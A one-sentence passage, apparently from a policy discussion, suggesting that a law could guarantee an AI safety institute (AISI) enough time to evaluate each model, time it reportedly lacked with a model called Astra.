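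A law could also guarantee AISI enough time with each model, which it did not have with Astra.
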